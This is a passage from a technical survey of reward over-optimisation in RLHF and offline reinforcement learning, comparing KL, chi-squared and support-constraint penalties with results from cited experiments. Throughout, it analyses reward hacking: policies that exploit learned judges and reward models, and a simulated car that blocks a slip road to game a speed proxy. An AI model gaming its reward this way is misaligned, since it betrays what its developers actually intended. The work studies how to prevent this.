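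The assumption of independent rewards is hard to reconcile with this test. All 128 prompts were new, so the proxies had not been trained on any of the responses they scored. If the rewards were all independent, the proxies could not have done better than chance. The theory allows for better results only by treating some responses as suitable for several prompts, which is the role of p, but a real reward model generalises from features that good answers share. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the theory's explanation of it.

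The budgets in the table are also a poor guide to reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work. Their theory would justify at most 14.5 nats of KL divergence for a million comparisons, yet PPO's gold reward peaked at nearly twice that in the runs by Wang and colleagues. The theory describes a policy whose divergence comes entirely from finding better responses, while much of PPO's divergence comes from other changes.

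### A sweep of penalty weights against a learned judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty with larger and newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 120 billion parameters, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller language models to reproduce its scores and used these "judges" as reward models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, but the test of the KL penalty used a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its score directly. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with GRPO.

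Without a KL penalty, the policy's scores from the trained judge rose while its scores from the gold standard fell. Liu and colleagues then tried penalty weights of λ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every policy still exploited the trained judge, and in much the same way.

They write that policies reached high scores from the trained judge when the weight was "larger than 0.01". This may be a slip for "smaller", since a heavier penalty should make high scores harder to reach. Either way, they report exploitation at every weight.

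The penalty may have worked less well because it measured distance from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas the judge was trained on responses from a varied pool of models. Staying near the reference policy therefore did not guarantee staying near the judge's training data.

The weights may also have been too small. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to a prompt, so λ = 0.1 subtracts roughly a tenth of a standard deviation per nat. Under the formula for the optimal policy, if one response scores one standard deviation above another, its probability relative to the other would grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This estimate is rough because the standard deviation changes during training, but it suggests that even the largest penalty left the policy plenty of room to move away from the reference policy. The sweep shows that four common-looking weights failed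 against one judge, but a much larger weight might have worked.

### Why many recipes drop the penalty

Many training recipes from 2025 and 2026 have no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues cite Open-Reasoner-Zero, which trained models to reason using PPO and rule-based rewards, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO for long chains of reasoning. DAPO's developers argued that a policy may move far from its starting point if it reasons better as a result. Ackermann and colleagues also cite two large models trained without the penalty, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. Kimi K2, another large model, was trained with it.

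Most of these recipes are for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as mathematics problems where a program compares the final answer with the correct one. That comparison is just as accurate when the working looks nothing like the reference policy's, so the main reason for staying close to the reference policy disappears. The penalty still slows training and discourages useful changes along with harmful ones.

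Experiments with automatic checks show the trade-off. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes training a model to prove theorems. Raising λ to 0.1 prevented a decline in the share of theorems the model could prove when given many attempts, but did not substantially improve on the base model. A penalty may not help even when the check is imperfect. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a heavier penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

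The accuracy of learned rewards, however, does depend on which responses the policy writes. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF. Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting the penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or a language-model judge.

Their own experiments support the warning. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with and without a KL penalty, using three sources of reward. For the reward model, the figures below are win rates against reference answers. GPT-4.1-Nano provided the training preferences and also judged the final responses. For the other two sources, the figures are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

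| Source of reward | Policy size (parameters) | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
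| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The rule and the judge graded the same kind of problem for the same models, so comparing their rows isolates the effect of the reward's source. With the rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. This difference is very large, but it comes from one run with the penalty and one without. The smaller model's gain of 3.5 points with the judge is within the variation between random seeds.

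Wang and colleagues object to the penalty even for learned rewards. They call it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty proxy by keeping the policy in a smaller region, but does not correct the proxy. They prefer to adjust the reward. Their objection is a reason to look for something better than the penalty, but it does not make training against an uncorrected reward model any safer.

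### Comparing at a fixed distance and at the end of a run

A KL penalty can produce a much better policy even if it doesn't change how true reward varies with distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance, but a developer who trains for a fixed number of steps compares the resulting policies, which may be at very different distances.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 in Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. With these invented values, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps. At that rate, a run that reached 25 nats after 500 steps would reach about 100 nats after 1,000.

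| Run | Final distance | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, 1,000 steps | 100 nats | 0.79 |
| No penalty, stopped after 500 steps | 25 nats | 1.78 |
| Light penalty, 1,000 steps | 81 nats | 1.09 |
| Moderate penalty, 1,000 steps | 25 nats | 1.78 |
| Heavy penalty, 1,000 steps | 1 nat | 1.00 |

All five policies lie on the same curve, so the penalty doesn't increase the gain at any given distance. After 1,000 steps, however, the moderate penalty more than doubles the gain. The light penalty lets the policy move well past the peak, and the heavy one keeps it far short of the peak.

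The judge experiments by Ackermann and colleagues broadly fit this account. When they trained the 0.5-billion-parameter model without regularisation, its true accuracy peaked early and then fell while the judge's score kept rising, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of the loss. The sweep by Liu and colleagues is also compatible with this account if all four weights were too small to keep the policy near the peak, but that is a guess, because they did not choose the weights to test it.

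The reward-model rows in Ackermann and colleagues' results are harder to explain. There, every method used early stopping based on the win rate during training, and the runs with a penalty still did four to nine points better. If a penalty only stopped a run early, the runs without one should have caught up.

Tuning may account for part of the gap, since the researchers could search for the best λ but had no equivalent setting to adjust in the runs without regularisation. An explicit penalty may also help more when nothing else slows the policy down. PPO's clipping slowed every policy in Gao and colleagues' runs, but it had no effect in Ackermann and colleagues' runs because they updated the policy only once per batch.

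Setting either λ or the stopping point well requires some measurement of the true reward, which outside synthetic experiments usually means asking people to judge new responses. Stopping at the wrong time matters less with a penalty, because another few hundred steps change the policy little once it has settled near its optimum. In the example without a penalty, the 500 steps after the 25-nat mark undo more than half of the gain.

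## Penalties that rise faster than KL

Because a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), a rare exploit can be worth its cost. A chi-squared penalty depends on the ratio itself. It uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − 1

where the average is over the policy's own responses. Like the KL divergence, it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

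### What an exploit costs

Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy, except that it gives one rare response with probability p instead of q. If p is small but much larger than q, the two divergences are roughly

KL ≈ p log(p/q) and χ² ≈ p²/q

Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds about 0.09 nats of KL divergence. Starting from one in a billion adds only 0.16 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 100 in the first case and 100,000 in the second. Under a KL penalty with λ = 1, the change improves the penalised objective if the response's proxy reward is more than about 9 points above average in the first case, or 16 in the second.

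### When reward errors have heavy tails

Whether a policy can find exploits that gain more reward than the KL penalty takes away depends on how often the reward model gives extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some distributions of scores, the KL penalty puts no limit on the proxy reward.

Their result concerns heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of a value above t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a power law such as 1/t³ is heavy-tailed. Suppose the proxy rewards of the reference policy's responses have a heavy upper tail and a finite mean. Then for any target reward and any KL allowance above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the allowance.

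The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, leaving their relative probabilities unchanged. These responses all score more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. If P(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL cost is at most about

(c/t) log(1/P(t))

With a heavy tail, for any positive a, log(1/P(t)) is smaller than a·t once t is large enough, so the penalty falls below a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the penalty shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain stays at c or above.

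The table shows this calculation for c = 10 with a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and a light tail, P(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold, t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 100,000,000 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats at any threshold. The same gain with the heavy tail requires almost no KL divergence as the threshold rises, but its chi-squared divergence keeps growing.

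If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference policy must have about the same true reward, though its proxy reward can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A larger λ doesn't rule it out, because the divergence that λ multiplies can be arbitrarily small. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence.

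They also prove that if the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as λ approaches zero.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

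Random samples rarely include extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts, but the chatbot's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chatbot, and its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher.

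These results suggest light-tailed errors, although the search covered only two small models and a tiny fraction of possible sequences. They do not show that a KL penalty is safe. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments to errors that depend on quality. They construct a case in which errors average zero at every level of quality, but only responses within one standard deviation of average quality have any error. Almost all very high scores then go to these middling responses. The three-response example does not need a heavy tail either, since the exploit dominates at λ = 1 even though the largest proxy reward is 10.

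### The chi-squared optimum

With a chi-squared penalty, the policy maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

To find the optimum, let w(y) be the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Increasing w(y) slightly changes the objective in proportion to

r(x, y) − 2λ(w(y) − 1)

Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one response means lowering others. At the optimum no such exchange helps, so this expression has the same value, ν, for every response that the policy still gives. Solving for w gives

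w(y) = 1 + (r(x, y) − ν) / (2λ)

If the right-hand side is negative, the response's probability is zero. If no response has zero probability, ν is the reference policy's average proxy reward.

Under the chi-squared penalty, the ratio therefore grows linearly with reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. With λ = 1, an extra 10 points of proxy reward multiplies a response's ratio by 22,026 under the KL penalty but adds 5 to it under the chi-squared penalty.

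The formula gives these policies for the three-response example. The values of λ cannot be compared with those for the KL penalty because they multiply a different quantity.

| λ | Plain | Better | Exploit | KL in nats | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 40% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 34% | 64% | 1.7% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.1545 | 0% | 97% | 3.2% | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.81 |
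| 0.05 | 0% | 91% | 9.3% | 1.43 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 77% | 23% | 1.97 | 3.05 | −0.37 |

The true reward peaks at 0.81, compared with at most 0.31 under a KL penalty. The peak occurs when λ is just small enough to eliminate the plain response. At smaller λ, any probability the exploit gains has to come from the better response.

At the peak, the policy is 1.25 nats from the reference policy. The KL-regularised optimum at almost the same distance had a true reward of about −0.9. In this example, changing the penalty produces a much better policy at almost the same KL distance, so it does more than change where training stops.

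The chi-squared penalty has limits too. While no response has reached zero, the formula for w implies that

gain in true reward = Cov(proxy reward, true reward) / (2λ)

where Cov is the covariance under the reference policy. In the example it is 0.158. If the exploit's proxy reward were above about 40 instead of 10, the covariance would be negative, and every value of λ would make the policy worse than the reference policy. The penalty also restrains rare responses that really are excellent, just as the KL penalty does.

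### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on the same relationship between proxy and true reward. They call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, ρ, is positive for the behaviour of some base policy, which in RLHF is π_ref. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

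This definition excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1, but it allows huge errors on behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. In one of the paper's simulations, cars merge onto a motorway. The true goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when cars drive as people do. A car trained on the proxy learned to stop on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic fast but trapped the cars behind it.

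Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) × [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Here σ_true and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The first term in the square brackets is the improvement in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. The second is the most that error could contribute to that improvement. It grows with the distance from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation approaches 1. Dividing the difference by ρ converts it into standard deviations of true reward.

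The proof scales both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for then has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also underlies Tang and colleagues' bound, changing the policy can raise the average of that part by at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²).

In the three-response example, ρ is about 0.59. The best chi-squared policy improves the proxy by 1.78 standard deviations, and the error term is 1.44. Dividing the difference by ρ gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward of 0.58 standard deviations, or 0.28 points. The actual gain is 0.51 points. For the KL-regularised optimum at λ = 1, the bound is −6.1 points, which allows a large loss, and the actual change is −4.9 points.

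A policy with a positive bound is certain to beat the base policy, but such a policy may not exist. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound. Maximising the bound still prevents reward hacking in such a problem, because the base policy has a bound of zero, but it may bring no improvement.

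Chi-squared divergence can also become very large for long responses. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is d nats, its chi-squared divergence is at least e^d − 1. At 10 nats this minimum is about 22,000, even if most of the change is harmless rewording. With ρ = 0.9, the proxy would then have to improve by 65 standard deviations before the bound became positive.

A developer also cannot measure ρ without knowing the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues show that an accurate reward model must have a high correlation. If its mean-squared error on the base policy's responses is at most 10% of the variance in true reward, then ρ is at least 0.9. A reward model trained on other models' responses may not be this accurate on the base policy's responses.

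### Chi-squared and KL penalties in RLHF

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties by training a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold score. They tried nine values of λ for each penalty, with five random seeds per value. The table gives the median gold score and standard deviation across seeds for seven of those values.

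| λ | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |

The base policy scored 16.37, and policies trained without a penalty scored 9.16 ± 0.80. With each penalty at its best λ, policies trained with chi-squared scored 16.94 ± 0.07 and those trained with KL scored 16.81 ± 0.27. The 0.13 gap is less than half the standard deviation of the KL runs, and far smaller than the drop of about 7 points from training without a penalty. This suggests that a well-tuned KL penalty does about as well as a well-tuned chi-squared one.

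The penalties differ more in how much tuning they need. The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy at five values of λ, spanning a factor of 100, while the KL penalty did so at only two, which differ by about a factor of three. Even at the best λ, one of the five KL runs produced a policy that won only 12% of comparisons against the base policy, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, whereas all five chi-squared policies won between 52% and 54%. The wider range of workable values would help a developer who cannot measure the true reward while choosing λ.

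### Tasks with many steps

For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to a policy's occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions it visits over time, with later steps given less weight. A KL penalty in RLHF usually compares action distributions instead, which give the probability of each possible action in a state.

The distinction disappears when a chatbot gives a single response to a prompt, because the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. For KL divergence, the two comparisons also agree when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

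In longer tasks, small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step, and another has a 2% chance. Their action distributions are almost identical, but after 50 steps the first policy has left the safe state 39% of the time and the second 64%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The result covers chi-squared, KL and a wide class of other divergences.

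One experiment used a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the base policy's actions, while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range.

Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the researchers trained another network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output estimates the log-ratio between the occupancy measures, which training then uses as a penalty. These are the median true rewards at the best λ for each method, in thousands:

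| Method | True reward |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy of states and actions | −47.6 |
| KL penalty on occupancy of states and actions | −48.9 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

Switching the penalty from actions to occupancy improved the result by about 25, while switching from KL to chi-squared improved it by about 1. In a simulation of pandemic policy, a KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and occupancy to matter for language models trained over several turns of conversation or with tools, where a model's actions affect what it encounters next.

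### Direct preference optimisation

Over-optimisation also affects methods that never train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the rearranged formula for the KL-regularised optimum, in which a response's reward is λ times its log-ratio plus λ log Z(x). The second term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. If people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss becomes

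−log σ(λ log(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − λ log(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)))

A developer can minimise this loss directly on the comparisons, without sampling new responses. The policy's log-ratios serve as an implicit reward model, which can be inaccurate for responses missing from the data.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate the problem with four responses. With n = 1,000 comparisons, the example looks like this:

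| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare A | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare B | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model can represent only these two reward functions. About 14% of the time, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so the data cannot show which function is correct. If training picks the wrong one, DPO with λ = 0.05 gives Rare B 96% probability and the safe response 4%.

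Both responses in the data have then become less likely. Huang and colleagues connect this to a pattern seen in practice, where DPO lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. A larger λ helps but leaves more probability on the poor response. Even at the best λ, about 0.145, DPO gives worthless responses 6% of the time.

### Supervised loss as an adversarial regulariser

One proposed remedy adds a supervised term to the DPO loss. The term is −λ log π(y|x), averaged over responses from a trusted baseline such as the reference policy, so it directly penalises the policy for giving those responses low probability. Zhihan Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the term also acts as an adversarial regulariser.

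Imagine an adversary who chooses the reward function. It must fit the comparisons reasonably well, but otherwise it should make the policy look as poor as possible relative to the baseline. For a given reward function r, the best KL-regularised policy, π_r, achieves a value of λ log Z(x). Subtracting the baseline's average reward, and replacing r with its formula in terms of π_r, gives

λ log Z(x) − E_baseline[r(x, y)] = −λ E_baseline[log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

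The reference probabilities do not depend on r, so the adversary in effect minimises the supervised term. Adding the DPO loss makes the reward function fit the comparisons.

In this derivation, the adversary chooses first and the policy responds. Protecting against the worst case requires the policy to choose first, and the two orders are equivalent only under certain conditions. Huang and colleagues point out that the existing guarantees assume a form of convexity that large language models do not satisfy.

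They also show that the method fails in examples like the one with four responses. The two candidate reward functions lead to policies that are identical except that Rare A and Rare B are swapped. Both policies give the reference policy's responses the same average log-probability, so the supervised term is the same for both. This is a worst case with only two candidate policies. A real network can represent many more, and the term may still help in practice.

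### Chi-squared preference optimisation and coverage

Huang and colleagues instead change the penalty behind DPO. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), replaces each log w in the DPO loss with

w + log w

where w is again π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). This takes one line of code, apart from a limit on how large the difference between the two terms can become. The new expression corresponds to a penalty of λ times the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part is there for a technical reason: a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, and the ratio then no longer reveals its reward.

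If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal ratio under this penalty is at most 1 + R/λ, up to a constant factor. Under a KL penalty it can be as large as e^(R/λ). In the four-response example, with the same mistaken reward and λ = 0.05, χPO gives Rare B a probability of 0.5% and the safe response more than 99%.

The method's guarantee depends on coverage, or how well the comparisons represent the responses that a policy gives. For a policy π, Huang and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

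C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

A low value means good coverage. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, and a policy that always gives a one-in-a-thousand response has a coefficient of 1,000. With a suitable λ and n comparisons, χPO's true reward falls short of any chosen policy's by at most an amount proportional to

√(C(π) / n)

The data therefore need to cover only the policy the developer hopes to match. With DPO, the data must cover every policy the model could represent, so covering a good policy well is not enough.

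Let ε be the typical error in estimated reward differences between the reference policy's responses. As in Tang and colleagues' bound, the harm from that error on a new policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the reference. A penalty of λχ² eventually outgrows this bound, so the harm exceeds the penalty by at most about ε²/λ. A KL penalty may never exceed the bound, because the chi-squared divergence can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. A large λ also holds the policy back from good responses, which loses about λC(π), so the best λ balances this loss against the remaining harm.

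The guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the optimal policy. If preferences do not come from a single underlying score, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a guarantee of this kind. The guarantee's constant grows exponentially with the range of true rewards, and includes a factor of about 22,000 for a range of 5 points. The best λ also depends on the coverage of the policy that the developer wants to match, which is unknown.

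The experiments tested the method on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with baseline summaries. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
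| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The two methods are indistinguishable with the usual DPO settings (first row). With longer training or a smaller λ, DPO gets much worse, while χPO loses much less. This is partly because the same λ imposes a stronger penalty in χPO, which also kept its policies closer to the reference policy in KL. A fairer comparison would tune λ separately for each method, which would require testing more than two values. As in the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the chi-squared penalty greatly reduced the damage from poorly chosen settings but did not clearly improve on the best KL result.

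## Limiting which responses are allowed instead of how often they occur

KL and chi-squared penalties both grow as the policy changes how often it gives a response, even if the response is good and well represented in the reward model's training data. A support constraint avoids this penalty because it forbids only responses that are absent from the data. The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, as does the term "behaviour regularisation".

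### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns only from a fixed record of what an earlier behaviour policy did, rather than by acting and observing the results as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The behaviour policy may be a person, a hand-designed controller or a mixture of several policies. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) lists robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as areas where collecting new experience can be expensive or dangerous.

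The record consists of steps, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. A common way to learn from it is Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate Q(s, a) using the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers every possible action a′, including actions that nobody took in that state. The network's values for those actions are guesses, and the maximum tends to pick guesses that are too high.

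The inflated value then enters the target for the previous step. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) show in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that the error after each round of training is at most that round's new error plus γ times the largest error from the next state. With γ = 0.99, new errors of 1 point per round could build up to 100 points. When they trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot, its value estimates became very large while its actual scores were negative. More recordings did not fix this. Like the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained on recorded conversations, the robot could not try the overrated actions and correct its estimates.

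RLHF shares only part of this problem. The policy can write new responses and the reward model scores them at once, which corrects the value network, but only towards the proxy reward. The reward model learned from a fixed set of comparisons, so if it overrates a response, sampling that response again repeats the error.

Text is simpler than robotics because the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token, so the result of each action is known in advance. Dai and colleagues apply the offline idea to RLHF by treating the reward model's training responses as the recorded data. They assume the reward model has learned the preferences about those responses well.

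### Penalising the policy or its value estimates

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, brought several offline methods into one framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). The actor is the policy, and the critic is the network that estimates Q. The framework allows a penalty in two places. The first is the objective that the policy maximises in each state:

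E[Q(s, a)] − λ D(π(·|s), b(·|s))

Here the average is over the policy's own actions, and D is a measure of divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy b. The second is the target for the critic:

r + γ [Q(s′, a′) − λ D(π(·|s′), b(·|s′))]

where a′ is an action that the policy would take in the next state. A policy penalty appears only in the first formula, while a value penalty appears in both.

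Value penalties and policy penalties can rank actions differently when an action leads to unfamiliar behaviour later. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10, but only through a next step where the policy's divergence from the data is 4, and another leads to a reward of 6 through familiar steps. With λ = 2 and γ = 1, a value penalty lowers the first action's estimate from 10 to 2, below the second action's 6. A policy penalty leaves the estimates at 10 and 6 and has no effect until the policy reaches the later step. The per-token KL penalty in RLHF is a value penalty when it is part of the reward that the value network is trained to predict.

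Wu and colleagues compared the two on four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million steps for each robot. The value penalty did slightly better in most cases with all four divergences they tried, but it was slightly more sensitive to tuning. No divergence was consistently best, though KL wrongly appeared to be worse when they reused settings chosen for another divergence. They selected the final settings by running the trained policies in the simulators, which a truly offline learner could not do.

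### When the data contain many poor actions

The penalties in BRAC are distribution constraints, because they compare how often the policy and the data choose each action. A support constraint sets only a lower limit on how common an action must be in the data:

if b(a|s) ≤ ε, then π(a|s) = 0

where ε is a small threshold. Kumar and colleagues argue that a distribution constraint is too strict when the behaviour policy is poor. If it acts almost at random, a policy that must resemble it will also act almost at random, even when the data show clearly which actions are good.

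Suppose a state has ten equally common actions, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the optimal policy picks the good action only 23% of the time. Lowering λ to 0.15 raises this to 99%, but the same λ applies in every state. In another state, one sensible action worth 0 may make up 99.9% of the data, while the critic mistakenly assigns a rare action a value of 2. The policy then takes the rare action 0.7% of the time at λ = 1 and almost always at λ = 0.15. A support constraint with ε at 1% solves both problems, since it allows all ten actions in the first state and forbids the rare one in the second.

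Wu and colleagues looked for this advantage and did not find it. KL worked as well as the measure Kumar and colleagues had chosen to approximate a support constraint, and two divergences designed to match support brought no clear benefit. Wu and colleagues suggested that noise in their datasets had varied the states more than the actions within each state. They expected the distinction to matter more in problems such as contextual bandits, where a learner sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. RLHF has this form when a whole response counts as one action.

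In *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) call a dataset heteroskedastic if the variety of behaviour in it differs greatly between states. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. In such data, no single λ suits every state, and Singh and colleagues prove a limit on how much a distribution constraint can safely improve on the behaviour policy, even with the best λ.

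They illustrate the problem with a maze. The recorded actions mostly lead towards the goal in its narrow corridors but are close to random in its wide rooms. Policies trained with two standard distribution-constraint methods wandered in the rooms, and weakening the constraints made them hit the corridor walls. Policies trained with the researchers' method, ReDS, reached the goal 80% of the time.

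ReDS modifies conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions. CQL therefore raises the values of poor actions that are common in the data. ReDS trains an extra model to find these poor actions and lowers their values, so the policy can concentrate on the good ones. The table shows success rates on robot tasks and how much the policy's divergence from the data varied across states.

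| Task | Variation in divergence | CQL | CQL with ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into bins, easy | 7.9 | 31.2% | 31.4% |
| Picking and placing | 48.7 | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Sorting into bins, hard | 59.6 | 6.1% | 23.1% |

The benefit grows with the variation, as the theory predicts. In maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, ReDS raised the score from 55 to 73 in a medium maze and from 42 to 53 in a large one when the data were highly uneven. With less uneven data, it gained one point in the medium maze and lost five in the large one. The usual benchmark datasets for these mazes vary much less, which may be why support constraints seemed unnecessary in earlier comparisons. But such constraints are difficult to enforce. Kumar and colleagues' method, which also aims to constrain support, scored 0 on all four of these maze datasets.

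RLHF data probably vary in a similar way. Most recorded answers to a simple factual question will agree, while answers to a request for a poem will differ widely in content and quality.

### Penalties that apply only outside the support

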